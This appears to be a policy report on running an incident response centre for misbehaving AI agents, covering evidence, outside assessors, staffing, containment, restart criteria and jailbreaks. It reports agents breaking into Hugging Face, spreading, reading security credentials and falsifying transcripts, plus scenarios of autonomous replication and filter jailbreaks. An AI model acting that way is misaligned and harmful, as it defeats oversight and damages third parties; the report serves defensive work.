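If agents are doing serious damage, the developer should stop them immediately and accept some loss of evidence. Traditional advice is to wait longer before acting. Security Magazine describes a joint advisory from national cyber agencies that lists common mistakes in incident response, including acting on affected systems too early, resetting passwords too soon and failing to save important logs. Early action can alert an attacker, who then changes tactics. This matters less if a developer can pause all its agents simultaneously. A victim can't pause them, so it may still have to choose between watching the intruder and locking it out. Hugging Face would have had little time to watch, because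 the agents spread through its systems in less than 13 hours.

Analysts will need AI to read the evidence, but they should keep its summaries separate from the original records. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA treats AI outputs as derived data and wants agencies to record enough detail for others to reproduce and challenge a result. METR's investigators relied on AI for much of their reading and needed to be able to trace its outputs back to the transcripts.

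Some evidence never exists because the customer has zero data retention, an arrangement under which a model provider does not store the customer's prompts or the model's answers, although exceptions vary. This protects private conversations, but it may leave nobody able to reconstruct what an agent did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 3 December the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what its AI did and the human instructions behind those actions. The memo gives zero data retention as an example, but creates no new legal duty to keep records. A reasonable compromise would be to keep an agent's commands and network connections for a few months, and delete its conversations sooner.

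### Altered records and unclear authorship

Logs are good evidence only if the agent could not change them. In July, according to METR, OpenAI's agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. METR found only small falsifications, but an investigator who relied on those transcripts alone could still have been wrong about what an agent did.

A tamper-resistant log accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit or delete old ones. It should be on a separate system, with credentials that neither the agents nor their ordinary administrators hold. This matters because the secrets OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security tools. Analysts should also compare the transcripts with records from the machines that received the commands, since an agent would have to falsify both to hide what it did.

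Even accurate records may not identify which agent acted, because many agents can share an account, and an agent that uses stolen credentials will appear in the logs under their owner's name. OpenAI's agents also chose their own names and gave each other work, so the agent that ran a command was often not the one that planned it. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of a group project, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name. The agent that started the main message board had used the name, but it usually referred to a successor that used it too.

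Preparation can solve part of this. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, advises companies to list in advance the accounts, access keys and delegation tokens their AI systems use. If each agent has its own credentials, investigators can use the logs to tell agents apart, but not to establish why an agent acted. The agent's written reasoning helps, but investigators should not assume it is complete or honest.

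### How outsiders have obtained access

The investigation of the July incident began as a two-day visit. Investigators from METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July, nine days after OpenAI discovered the link between its agents and Hugging Face. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August to answer questions and run more experiments, and again on 15 August to work with a more complete set of transcripts. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. OpenAI was generous with access, but the final visit still began 26 days after the link was discovered.

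OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and reported that it had not, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A response centre would need to budget for this access or rely on the developer to provide it for free.

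OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, an established security firm, to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. This partly answers critics who ask why developers don't use such firms, although METR and Redwood, rather than CrowdStrike, published an independent account of the agents' behaviour.

Since then, developers have started to let assessors in before an incident. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access", and compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero also noted (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*,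 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had reached agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study or test AI models.

| Arrangement | Scope | What the company can remove | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
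| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July | Any non-public information | Own report, with a statement on whether important information is missing |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Sensitive information, through "narrow" redactions | No company veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Agreed with each assessor | Confidential information | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |

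Delaying a warning about an escaped agent could be dangerous, even if the same delay would be harmless for a study of a model's general behaviour. The centre's agreements could therefore give developers time to check a full report for trade secrets, but should not let them delay the few facts that victims need to protect themselves.

Evaluators also need more than access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers expertise and repeatable tests important too. Anthropic says evaluators should also be independent and should not own shares in the company they assess. But an evaluator that owns no shares in a developer can still depend on it for permission to do its work.

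### What METR could see and what it could publish

Outside reviewers may see more than the public does. When METR reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about the dangers of automating AI research, it used a version with five passages that the public version lacks. METR also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It tried to mark where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. For a response centre, asking questions may be the most useful part of such access, because a developer's first account of an incident will have gaps that only the developer's staff can fill.

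An accurate public statement can also leave out something important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an August report by Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In an incident, a developer could also accurately say that an agent had reached "fewer than 50" machines when it had reached 49.

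A centre may be allowed to publish its conclusions but not the evidence behind them. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, which seems broader than the "narrow" redactions it had described three weeks earlier. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and list the types of evidence it could not discuss. A centre should insist on the same right, so that readers can tell when they have to take a conclusion on trust.

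The evidence can also change. In May, METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of the February report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. A centre should likewise date its findings and state which version of a developer's account it used, especially in the first days of an incident.

### Whether standing access is a security hole

Security staff at a developer could reasonably object to giving outsiders permanent access. Every additional account gives attackers another way in, and an intruder who took over the centre's accounts might reach several developers at once. Assessors also learn where the defences are weak. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A list of those vulnerabilities would help a spy, or an agent trying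 to avoid detection.

The argument for arranging access in advance is that access arranged during an emergency comes too late. Nine days passed between OpenAI's discovery in July and the investigators' arrival, even though OpenAI wanted them there. A less willing developer could take longer than that to negotiate a confidentiality agreement. Meanwhile, logs may expire, and the people who understand the system may be too busy to explain it.

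Both arguments are sound, but the second requires only that the developer and the centre settle the terms in advance. They could sign the agreement, vet a few named analysts and set up accounts that stay switched off until an emergency. One person from each side would then have to approve switching them on. The analysts would work on the developer's equipment, so that the transcripts stay there, and the developer would record everything they opened. The accounts would close after two weeks unless both sides renewed them. Regular drills would show whether the accounts still worked.

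This arrangement would be perhaps an hour slower than permanent access, but an intruder would find far less on an ordinary day. Its main weakness is that the developer could refuse to switch the accounts on. Embedded assessors could help because they are already inside, provided their contracts let them call the centre when they see an urgent danger to outsiders. But they would not catch everything. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in July, and six people could have read only a tiny fraction of their transcripts.

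## Staffing a centre around the clock

Emergency accounts that are kept switched off are useful only if someone at the centre is on duty to switch them on. Much of the Hugging Face case happened at weekends, when a centre that kept office hours would have been closed. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on Saturday 27 June, and colleagues found the break-in on Sunday 5 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to the link came on Sunday 19 July.

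Human attackers may deliberately choose nights and weekends. Sophos' *Navigating Cybersecurity with an Effective SOC* reports that 88% of ransomware attacks begin outside standard business hours. However, Sophos sells round-the-clock monitoring, and 76% of all hours fall outside a 40-hour working week anyway. An AI agent has no reason to prefer the night, but about three quarters of its activity will still happen while an office-hours centre is closed.

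### The work of the night desk

Suppose a developer's engineer rings at 3 am on a Sunday and says that a test agent has got into a hospital's network. The duty officer first gets the few details the centre needs to accept a report. In a survey of computer security teams, the Software Engineering Institute (2003) noted that callers may be under great stress and that staff often have to calm them down to get the facts.

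Next, the officer confirms who is calling, because someone pretending to work for a developer could otherwise persuade the hospital to switch off healthy systems. An older edition of NIST's incident handling guide advises teams to keep instructions for verifying each contact's identity alongside the phone numbers. The simplest check is to ring back on a number from the centre's own list.

The officer then judges how urgent the call is. This one can't wait until morning, so the officer rings the hospital, wakes a network specialist and someone who knows the model, and writes down what each person agrees to do. CISA's 24-hour operations centre, CISA Central, sends its first situation report on an event within 60 minutes, which would be a sensible target here too.

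The duty officer doesn't have to be an expert on AI models. In *How to Setup Up CSIRT and SOC* (Taurins, 2020), one sector's response team said that its members' front-line desks received every alert and that the team saw only those the desks passed on. But someone has to be on duty to receive the alerts. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal arrived at 2.42 am, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

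In the Software Engineering Institute's survey, 59% of security teams kept business hours and only 24% were open around the clock. A common complaint was that callers could not tell whom to contact in an after-hours emergency. The survey is more than 20 years old, so the proportions have probably changed.

### How many people it takes

A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If leave and training take up a fifth of their time, each person is available for 32 hours a week and filling the seat takes 5.25 people. The Software Engineering Institute's estimate for a basic hotline was four to six. Even that may be too few, since the survey cites advice that responders should spend only 55–65% of their time on incidents. At 60%, filling one seat takes seven people.

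An officer working alone can't answer a second call while waking a biologist, so two seats are a more realistic minimum. Filling both around the clock takes 10.5 people.

The centre also needs analysts to investigate the reports. If 30 reports arrive each day and each takes six hours of work, the centre needs 180 analyst-hours a day, which means 7.5 analysts at work at any moment and about 39 on the payroll. The number of reports and the hours per report are assumptions, because no AI response centre exists to supply real figures.

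The estimate of six hours is less certain than the estimate of 30 reports. In 1994 a member of AusCERT, an Australian response team, suggested that a full-time handler could comfortably take one new incident a day, or roughly eight hours for each. The table keeps the number of reports at 30 and varies only the hours.

| Hours per report | Analysts at work at any moment | Analysts on the payroll |
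|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 39 |
| 8 | 10 | 53 |
| 12 | 15 | 79 |

The number of reports depends on the reporting threshold. If a centre receives 1,000 a year, or fewer than three a day, and each takes six hours, four analysts could handle them all. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes more people than that, so a centre's size depends mostly on its opening hours unless it receives many reports, in which case it depends mostly on their number.

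These figures are averages, but reports come in bursts. If 60 arrived in one day after a major break-in, a team of 39 would end the day with 180 hours of work left over. If 30 then arrived every day, the team would never catch up. The centre therefore needs either spare analysts or permission to put minor reports aside.

With two seats at the desk and 39 analysts, the centre would employ about 50 people. That would be large for a response team, at least by the standards of 2003. In the Software Engineering Institute's survey, 31% of teams had one to five full-time staff, another 31% had six to ten, and only one team had more than 100. One European team served a country with a fifth of one person's time, mostly by passing reports to the right organisation.

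The size of CISA's operations desk is not public. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) lists 827 positions in the integrated operations division, which runs the desk but also covers regional staff, intelligence and planning. The government wanted to cut the division to 500 positions. The US safety institute had about $10 million a year in mid-2025, and employing 50 specialists would probably have taken most of it. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, just enough to keep one seat staffed day and night.

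### Night shifts, on-call specialists and desks abroad

A full night shift gives the fastest response because everyone is already awake, but it is wasteful. Keeping one expert at a desk around the clock in each of five fields, such as AI models, networks, cloud services, biology and law, would take 26 people. On most nights the majority of them would have nothing to do.

Putting the experts on call is cheaper. Four people in each field could each be on call one week in four, and all 20 would also do a normal day's work. The drawback is a delay of perhaps half an hour while someone wakes up and reads the notes. The agents at Hugging Face took several hours to spread through its systems, so half an hour is tolerable if the desk can ring the developer straight away. A bigger worry is that a tired specialist at home may want the problem to be small. It is not publicly known whether that influenced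 OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June.

The third arrangement spreads the desk over several time zones, so that each office works during its own day. A textbook from the publisher Packt recommends this "follow-the-sun" model to organisations that already have offices around the world. It spares people from night work, but three offices that each cover eight hours a day, weekends included, still need 5.25 people per seat between them. The centre would also hold confidential reports in three countries, each with its own courts and intelligence agencies.

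Having three offices also means three handovers a day between people who rarely meet. *Passing the Baton* (2026) notes that there is little research on shift handovers in incident response teams, though there is much in other fields, and that handovers between teams may need different techniques from handovers within a team. A handover during an incident could cover the current situation, what staff have done, what they are doing now and what might come next. The last is easy to neglect. If the outgoing shift forgot to mention that a developer planned to restart its tests in the morning, the incoming shift would not know to object.

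A new centre should probably start with two generalists awake in one place and specialists on call. It could add a desk abroad once it knows how many calls come at night.

### Finding and keeping the staff

Many response teams told the Software Engineering Institute that they took a long time to find people with the right skills and personality. An AI centre would look for an even rarer combination, since its analysts should be able to follow both a network log and an agent's written reasoning. AI developers want the same people and can usually pay them more.

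The US government has some room to pay extra, but not much. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA plans to limit its bonuses in the next fiscal year to "mission-critical positions that possess unusually high or unique qualifications". A specialist in model behaviour would presumably qualify, but the generalist who answers the phone at night might not. The centre can't make use of its specialists if it loses those generalists.

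CISA also shows how quickly a government can lose this capacity. About 1,000 employees have left during President Trump's second term, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). In February 2026, CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told Congress that if the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed, the agency would keep 888 of its 2,341 staff at work, many of them unpaid (*Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala*, 2026). The 24-hour operations centre would stay open, but incident response, training and exercises would be strained or delayed. Funding lapsed three days later, and the shutdown lasted until 30 April (GovCIO Media, *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*).

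A desk can keep answering the phone when there are too few people to pass the calls to. Former officials and industry partners told CyberScoop about unanswered requests for help, and doubted that CISA could handle a major crisis. Two of the critics it quotes, Caitlin Durkovich and Jeff Greene, have a firm that sells services CISA has scaled back, so they have a commercial reason to stress the gap. But the cuts are not in dispute. In August CISA stopped offering six types of free security assessment to infrastructure operators (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). CISA called the services redundant.

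The agency is now hiring again. The homeland security secretary wanted about 600 new staff, and by September hundreds of people had tentative offers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The 2027 budget request would remove 867 positions and leave 2,865. Adding 600 people to February's staff would bring the total to 2,941, so most of the positions to be removed are already empty, and the two plans conflict less than they seem to. But new recruits will need months of training, and McKay notes that the government's temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

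Even a rebuilt CISA might not get the calls about AI. The White House left the agency, which has an emergency phone line, out of the AI task force that is building a reporting system for developers. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Borrowing specialists from developers would bring in knowledge that the centre can't easily hire. Someone on loan from OpenAI might have recognised the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's evidence. But that person would have had a conflict of interest when the centre had to decide whether to warn the public, because they would have had a job to return to at OpenAI and might have owned shares in it. They might also have seen a rival's unreleased model while working on another case.

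The centre could let staff borrowed from AI developers explain their employer's systems but not decide how serious a case is, whom to warn or when to close it. For cases at other developers, they would see only what those developers allow. These limits would make borrowed staff less useful, and would be difficult to enforce at 3 am if only one person on duty understood the model. The centre's own employees should therefore staff the night desk.

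### What exercises have shown

In 2024 CISA held its first tabletop exercise on AI incidents. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour session with more than 50 experts from government and industry at a Microsoft site in Virginia. They talked through an imaginary cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system to find ways to share information and improve their plans. The published account doesn't report how well they did.

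A much larger exercise that April, CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), did produce findings. More than 2,200 participants spent three days responding to a fictional group that exploited badly configured cloud services. Participants did not have a good understanding of the federal government's arrangements for coordinating a major incident. They found that existing relationships were key to working together, even in such a technical and automated field. Many cloud customers were surprised by how little their provider could see of their systems during an incident. Hospitals that use AI agents could easily overestimate what developers can see in the same way, especially if their contracts forbid the developer to store any records.

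Both exercises involved an attacker, so neither tested what happens when an AI agent misbehaves without one. People also knew the exercises were coming, so they did little to test who answers at night. Few findings from AI exercises since 2024 are public. CISA runs Cyber Storm every two years, but the next one was due in 2026, the year of the long shutdown.

The most useful drill for a response centre would be small and unannounced. A tester could ring on a holiday weekend, claim to be a hospital under attack, and measure how long the desk takes to reach someone at a developer with the authority to pause agents. In a second drill, the centre could question a developer's plan to restart its tests, using only the facts that OpenAI had on 7 July. The centre should also ring every emergency number on its list once a month. This takes an hour or two and would reveal numbers that belong to people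 who have changed jobs.

### AI tools at the desk

AI could do much of the routine work of triage, such as translating reports, summarising logs and searching for server names that appear in two reports. If such tools cut the work on each report from six hours to two, the centre would need 13 analysts instead of 39. It would still need 10.5 people to keep two seats occupied.

The danger is that a tool wrongly dismisses an urgent report and nobody looks at it again. A simple safeguard is to let the tool raise a report's priority on its own but allow only a person to lower it. Analysts should also treat the evidence as hostile, because an agent's messages or an attacker's files may contain prompt injections.

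A centre should not depend on the model it is investigating. The developer may withdraw that model during the incident, perhaps because the centre asked it to. OpenAI withdrew its research model on 25 July. The model may also be susceptible to the same messages that caused other copies to misbehave. And if it runs on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to read the analysts' questions and learn what they suspect. METR could use OpenAI's models to investigate OpenAI's agents because OpenAI cooperated, but a centre can't assume that a developer will cooperate.

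The centre should have accounts with at least two developers and keep an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did when outside providers' filters blocked its attack log. The open-weight model may be weaker, so staff should practise with it before they need it. If two models disagree overnight about how urgent a report is, the duty officer should wake someone.

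## Stopping AI agents that misbehave

Once the duty officer has woken the right people, they have to stop an agent that nobody can quickly repair. Training repeatedly makes small changes to a vast number of weights to make the model more likely to do whatever scored well. No single weight is responsible for a tendency to break into other computers, so engineers can't find the faulty part and delete it.

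They may not know where the tendency came from either. One badly designed task may have rewarded cheating, or the model may have picked up the habit from many tasks that each looked harmless. Even partial explanations of the July 2026 break-in took more than a month to appear.

Even a developer that knows the cause has to change the training, repeat some of it and test the result, which will probably take weeks. Good test results would be only moderately reassuring. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, warn that models may behave differently in test environments. Going back to an older version of the model is quicker, but that version may have the same tendency. Responders therefore have to rely on containment during the emergency.

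### Containment step by step

Some decisions about stopping an agent can be made in advance. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, and software that enforces it automatically. The policy should make clear who is allowed to stop an agent, so that an engineer who finds a runaway agent at night does not have to work it out.

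To preserve evidence, the developer can pause the agents with their memory intact, a cloud provider can copy the machines it hosts, and the victim can save its own logs. The centre can give them all the same list of server names and times, so that they save records of the same event.

An agent's operator can stop it directly. If the operator is a business that rents access to a model, the model's developer can refuse its requests, which stops the agent because it cannot choose a next step without the model. A cloud provider can suspend the machines the agent runs on. The victim can only shut the agent out of its own network. The centre should ask the operator whether it has stopped one agent or every agent in the same test, because another agent may have taken over the work.

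**Responders should withdraw credentials and network access.** A stolen password works until its issuer cancels it, even if the agent that stole it is no longer running. The developer, the victim and any outside services therefore each have to cancel the credentials they issued. They should also end open sessions, since changing a password does not always do so. The centre can keep one list of exposed credentials and follow up with issuers that have not replied.

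**The developer, cloud providers and the victim each look for copies of the agent and tasks that are still running.** The developer compares what it meant to run with what is running, cloud providers check for machines that nobody can account for, and the victim looks for new accounts and scheduled tasks. NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to map in advance the places where an agent's work could continue, which makes the search much faster. Each searcher checks only the places it knows about, so the centre should tell each one what the others have found.

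The developer should phone the third parties it knows are affected to warn them. The centre can warn the others, describing what to look for without naming the developer. A government may have to contact operators of critical infrastructure, or another government if the agent has reached systems in that country.

**Verifying containment.** The developer has the best information about whether its containment works, but it also wants to restart the agent, so an outside evaluator should check its account. The centre can supply an evaluator if it has arranged access beforehand.

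### The first 72 hours of an imaginary incident

Suppose the engineer who rings at 3 am on a Sunday is running a test with 200 agents. One of them has entered a hospital's network using a password belonging to the supplier of the hospital's appointment software. The supplier has 60 other customers. The hospital also uses the developer's released model to summarise patients' notes.

| Hours after the call | What responders do | Who decides | What would be hard to reverse |
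|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Cut network access for all 200 agents and pause them; ring the hospital | Developer's on-call lead | Switching the machines off, which erases their memory |
| 1–3 | Block the agent's connection to the hospital; save logs on both sides | Hospital | Closing the whole network, which could delay treatment |
| 3–6 | Cancel the stolen password; start ringing the supplier's other customers | Supplier; centre | Sending a warning that names the wrong culprit |
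| 6–12 | Search for copies; find and pause one task still running in a rented cloud account | Developer; cloud provider | Deleting the task before anyone has copied it |
| 12–24 | Let outside analysts check the developer's account of events | Developer; centre | Telling a regulator or foreign government that the incident is over |
| 24–48 | Decide whether the released model might do the same; restrict its tools | Developer, or officials with legal powers | Withdrawing the model from hospitals that have no substitute |
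| 48–72 | Publish what is known; decide whether to restart the test | Developer's executives | Restarting the agents |

The centre warns the supplier's other customers before the search for copies is complete, so that they can check their own logs in the meantime. It should telephone them, because few will be reading email on a Sunday morning. One officer making five-minute calls would need five hours to reach all 60, so the officer should start with the hospitals.

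In the first few hours, everyone should keep separate notes of what they saw and what they think it means. The developer might report that the agent "was only looking for test data", when the logs show only that it opened a folder. By the second day, the outside analysts should be able to list the likely explanations, say how confident they are in each, and record where they disagree with the developer.

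The decision about the released model is the most difficult. Suppose the analysts estimate a 30% chance that it has the same tendency. The developer, or an official who has the authority and will have to answer for the result, must then decide how much disruption hospitals should accept because of that risk. The analysts are not the right people to make that decision.

Most early measures, such as pausing an agent or blocking a connection, are easy to undo, so responders should take them quickly. It would be sensible to require a second person's approval for anything in the last column of the table. The developer should be especially slow to delete the model that misbehaved, because deleting it would remove the only means of testing whether a later fix works.

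### What stopping costs

Turning off a test mainly delays the developer, but turning off a released model also affects people who had nothing to do with the incident. If a hospital uses the model to summarise patient notes, its doctors will have to read the full notes again and will see fewer patients that day. The centre should ask developers in advance which essential services use their models, and ask those services what they would do if a model were turned off.

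A hasty shutdown that erases evidence can also prolong the disruption, because the developer may have to keep every version off until it knows which one caused the incident.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the responders switch off. Suppose pausing a test for a day costs the developer $100,000, and a break-in would cost outsiders $10 million. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1%. But if withdrawing a released model costs its users $50 million a day, even the certainty of the same break-in would not justify withdrawing the model.

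Pausing an agent hurts the developer, whereas a break-in would mostly hurt outsiders, so on-call staff may wait for more certainty than they should. An automatic stop avoids this problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) compares such "circuit-breakers" to the halts that stop trading on a falling stock market, and recommends that they be quick to reset. Automatic stops suit test agents well, but they would be riskier on a released model because an attacker could trigger one to disrupt all of the model's users.

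Partial restriction is better when the danger comes from something the developer can turn off separately. In the example, the released model can summarise notes without running commands or opening network connections, so the developer can disable both abilities for everyone and leave the summaries working. The developer could also restrict only one version, one customer or one type of task.

Restricting a misbehaving agent only works if the restriction does not depend on the agent's cooperation. To keep an agent off the internet, the developer should remove its connection rather than instruct it to stay offline. The developer should stop all its agents if it cannot tell which ones took part in the incident, if it no longer trusts its records, or if the agents can still exchange messages.

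### When work can resume

The advice from NIST, NSA and CISA to verify containment and involve executives before a restart is voluntary, and a developer could claim to have done both after a short meeting. A centre could ask for something more specific:

1. The developer can account for every agent, copy and exposed credential.
2. Someone who did not build the containment has tried to break it and failed.
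3. The developer has replayed the records of the incident through its monitoring, and the monitoring raised an alarm early enough to matter.
4. Staff have stopped a full-sized group of agents in a drill and timed it.
5. Those affected know what happened and have had a chance to object.
6. A named executive has approved the restart in writing, after reading any dissenting views.

The second condition is the most likely to have helped before OpenAI's restart on 7 July, because it tests whether containment can withstand a flaw that nobody has found yet.

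Restarting with fewer agents is a sensible precaution, but it can easily miss a rare failure. If one agent in 10,000 would escape, a trial of 1,000 agents would have about a 90% chance of producing no escapes, while a full run of 30,000 would produce about three. Agents that work together may also behave differently in larger groups. The developer should therefore keep the tighter network limits after a successful trial, and the centre should ask for a second report a week or two later.

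If the developer restarts anyway, a voluntary centre can only object, record its objection and warn those at risk.

### Agents with no reachable operator

Stopping an agent is much easier when a developer is running it and responds when contacted. In each of the well-documented incidents of 2026, a developer or its contractor was running the test and could have switched the agents off once it noticed the problem. The victim of an unidentified agent has no known developer to ask for help, and may not know for days whether anyone controls the agent.

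This problem has two versions. In one, the person running the agent, such as a criminal, is hiding or refuses to stop it. This is already a practical concern. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported on 3 December that government agencies and critical infrastructure were facing more pervasive AI-fuelled attacks. Such an attack is not a control incident, but the victim needs the same help.

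In the other version, nobody is running the agent. It would need the stolen or openly published weights of a capable model, enough computing power to run them, and a way to keep using that computing power undetected.

The July agents' hacking skills suggest that getting into other people's machines is no longer the main obstacle. Staying there would be harder, because a large model needs expensive hardware and the owner is likely to notice when it is busy. Somani and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers had already seen warning signs of autonomous replication in advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually. A brief episode with no operator therefore seems plausible with present models, while one that lasts for months and spreads worldwide seems much less likely. That could change within a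 few model generations, so a centre should plan for the longer kind now.

The centre would work through the companies the agent depends on. It would first ask developers whether any of their accounts matched the agent's activity, because closing an account is the fastest remedy. If none matched, it would ask cloud and hosting companies to isolate the machines involved, preferably all at once, while national CSIRTs helped the victims. Gruetzemacher stresses that responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, or they will have to contain it again. This means rebuilding affected machines from clean copies before reconnecting them.

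Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should become a national emergency. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control by severity and persistence. Persistence is probably more useful to a duty officer, who can check whether the agent is still active after each attempt to stop it. It would be reasonable to alert a minister, even at night, after two failed attempts.

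Senior officials would then face choices they are poorly prepared to make. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's top security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and spread around the world.

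At first, the participants' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. They favoured confronting China if it was behind the attack, but cooperating with it rapidly if the cause was a rogue AI. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but thought the government had little ability to do so and did not know what the side effects would be.

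Of the exercise's 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The exercise assumed that the agents had already spread, so it did not assess how likely that is. It does show what a centre could prepare, including a list of systems that can be isolated safely, the people who can isolate them, and the manual backups.

For the most extreme case, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines shutting down the global internet, setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and using specialised AI against the rogue system. Shutting down the internet would also cut off the responders and many of the services they are trying to protect. No response centre should have the authority to order such measures. It should instead add night-time phone numbers for the largest cloud providers to its emergency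 contact list.

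## Responding to stolen weights and dangerous capabilities

Stopping an agent helps only briefly if other people can start one with the same abilities. A centre's options then depend on whether the developer still controls the model, users have learned a jailbreak, or someone has stolen or published the weights.

### Restricting a served model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), provides an early and still useful list of five kinds of measures: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing abilities or features, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company lets customers send more requests per hour, and somebody uses the resulting agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone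 except approved customers such as emergency services.

Developers were slow to plan for stolen weights and dangerous capabilities. Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. Events in 2026 showed where existing measures are weak.

A developer can block selected users only if it knows who they are. The US government's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, covered only foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer that wants to keep hospitals connected during an emergency therefore has to verify them beforehand.

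Some of that work is under way for security specialists. In October, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic had sorted these specialists' access into three tiers. OpenAI also has a tiered programme, and according to TechInformed it opposes both releasing such abilities without restriction and limiting them to a few selected organisations.

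Withdrawing a feature, such as web browsing or the option for customers to train the model further, does not help if the model's text answers are themselves dangerous, such as instructions for making a toxin. The developer can also try to train the ability out of the model, but the 2023 IAPS paper notes that the usual method only steers a model away from dangerous answers, so the ability may remain and a new jailbreak could still expose it.

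Going back to an older model leaves customers with a working model. Anthropic now does this for individual requests. When Fable's filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

Shutting down a model gets harder as people come to depend on it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams pointed out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products relied on them. Anthropic also withdrew Fable after three days, but by then it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

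### When a jailbreak spreads

The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic considered this minor because every other model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

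It trained a new filter anyway, and says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Fable returned on 1 July, so the repair and the negotiations with the government took less than three weeks. That is much faster than retraining a model, but a filter built for one technique may not stop a variation of it.

A filter also can't show who used the jailbreak before it was blocked. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A centre should ask for a search of such records straight away, because the oldest are deleted every day.

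Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that anyone can already get
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

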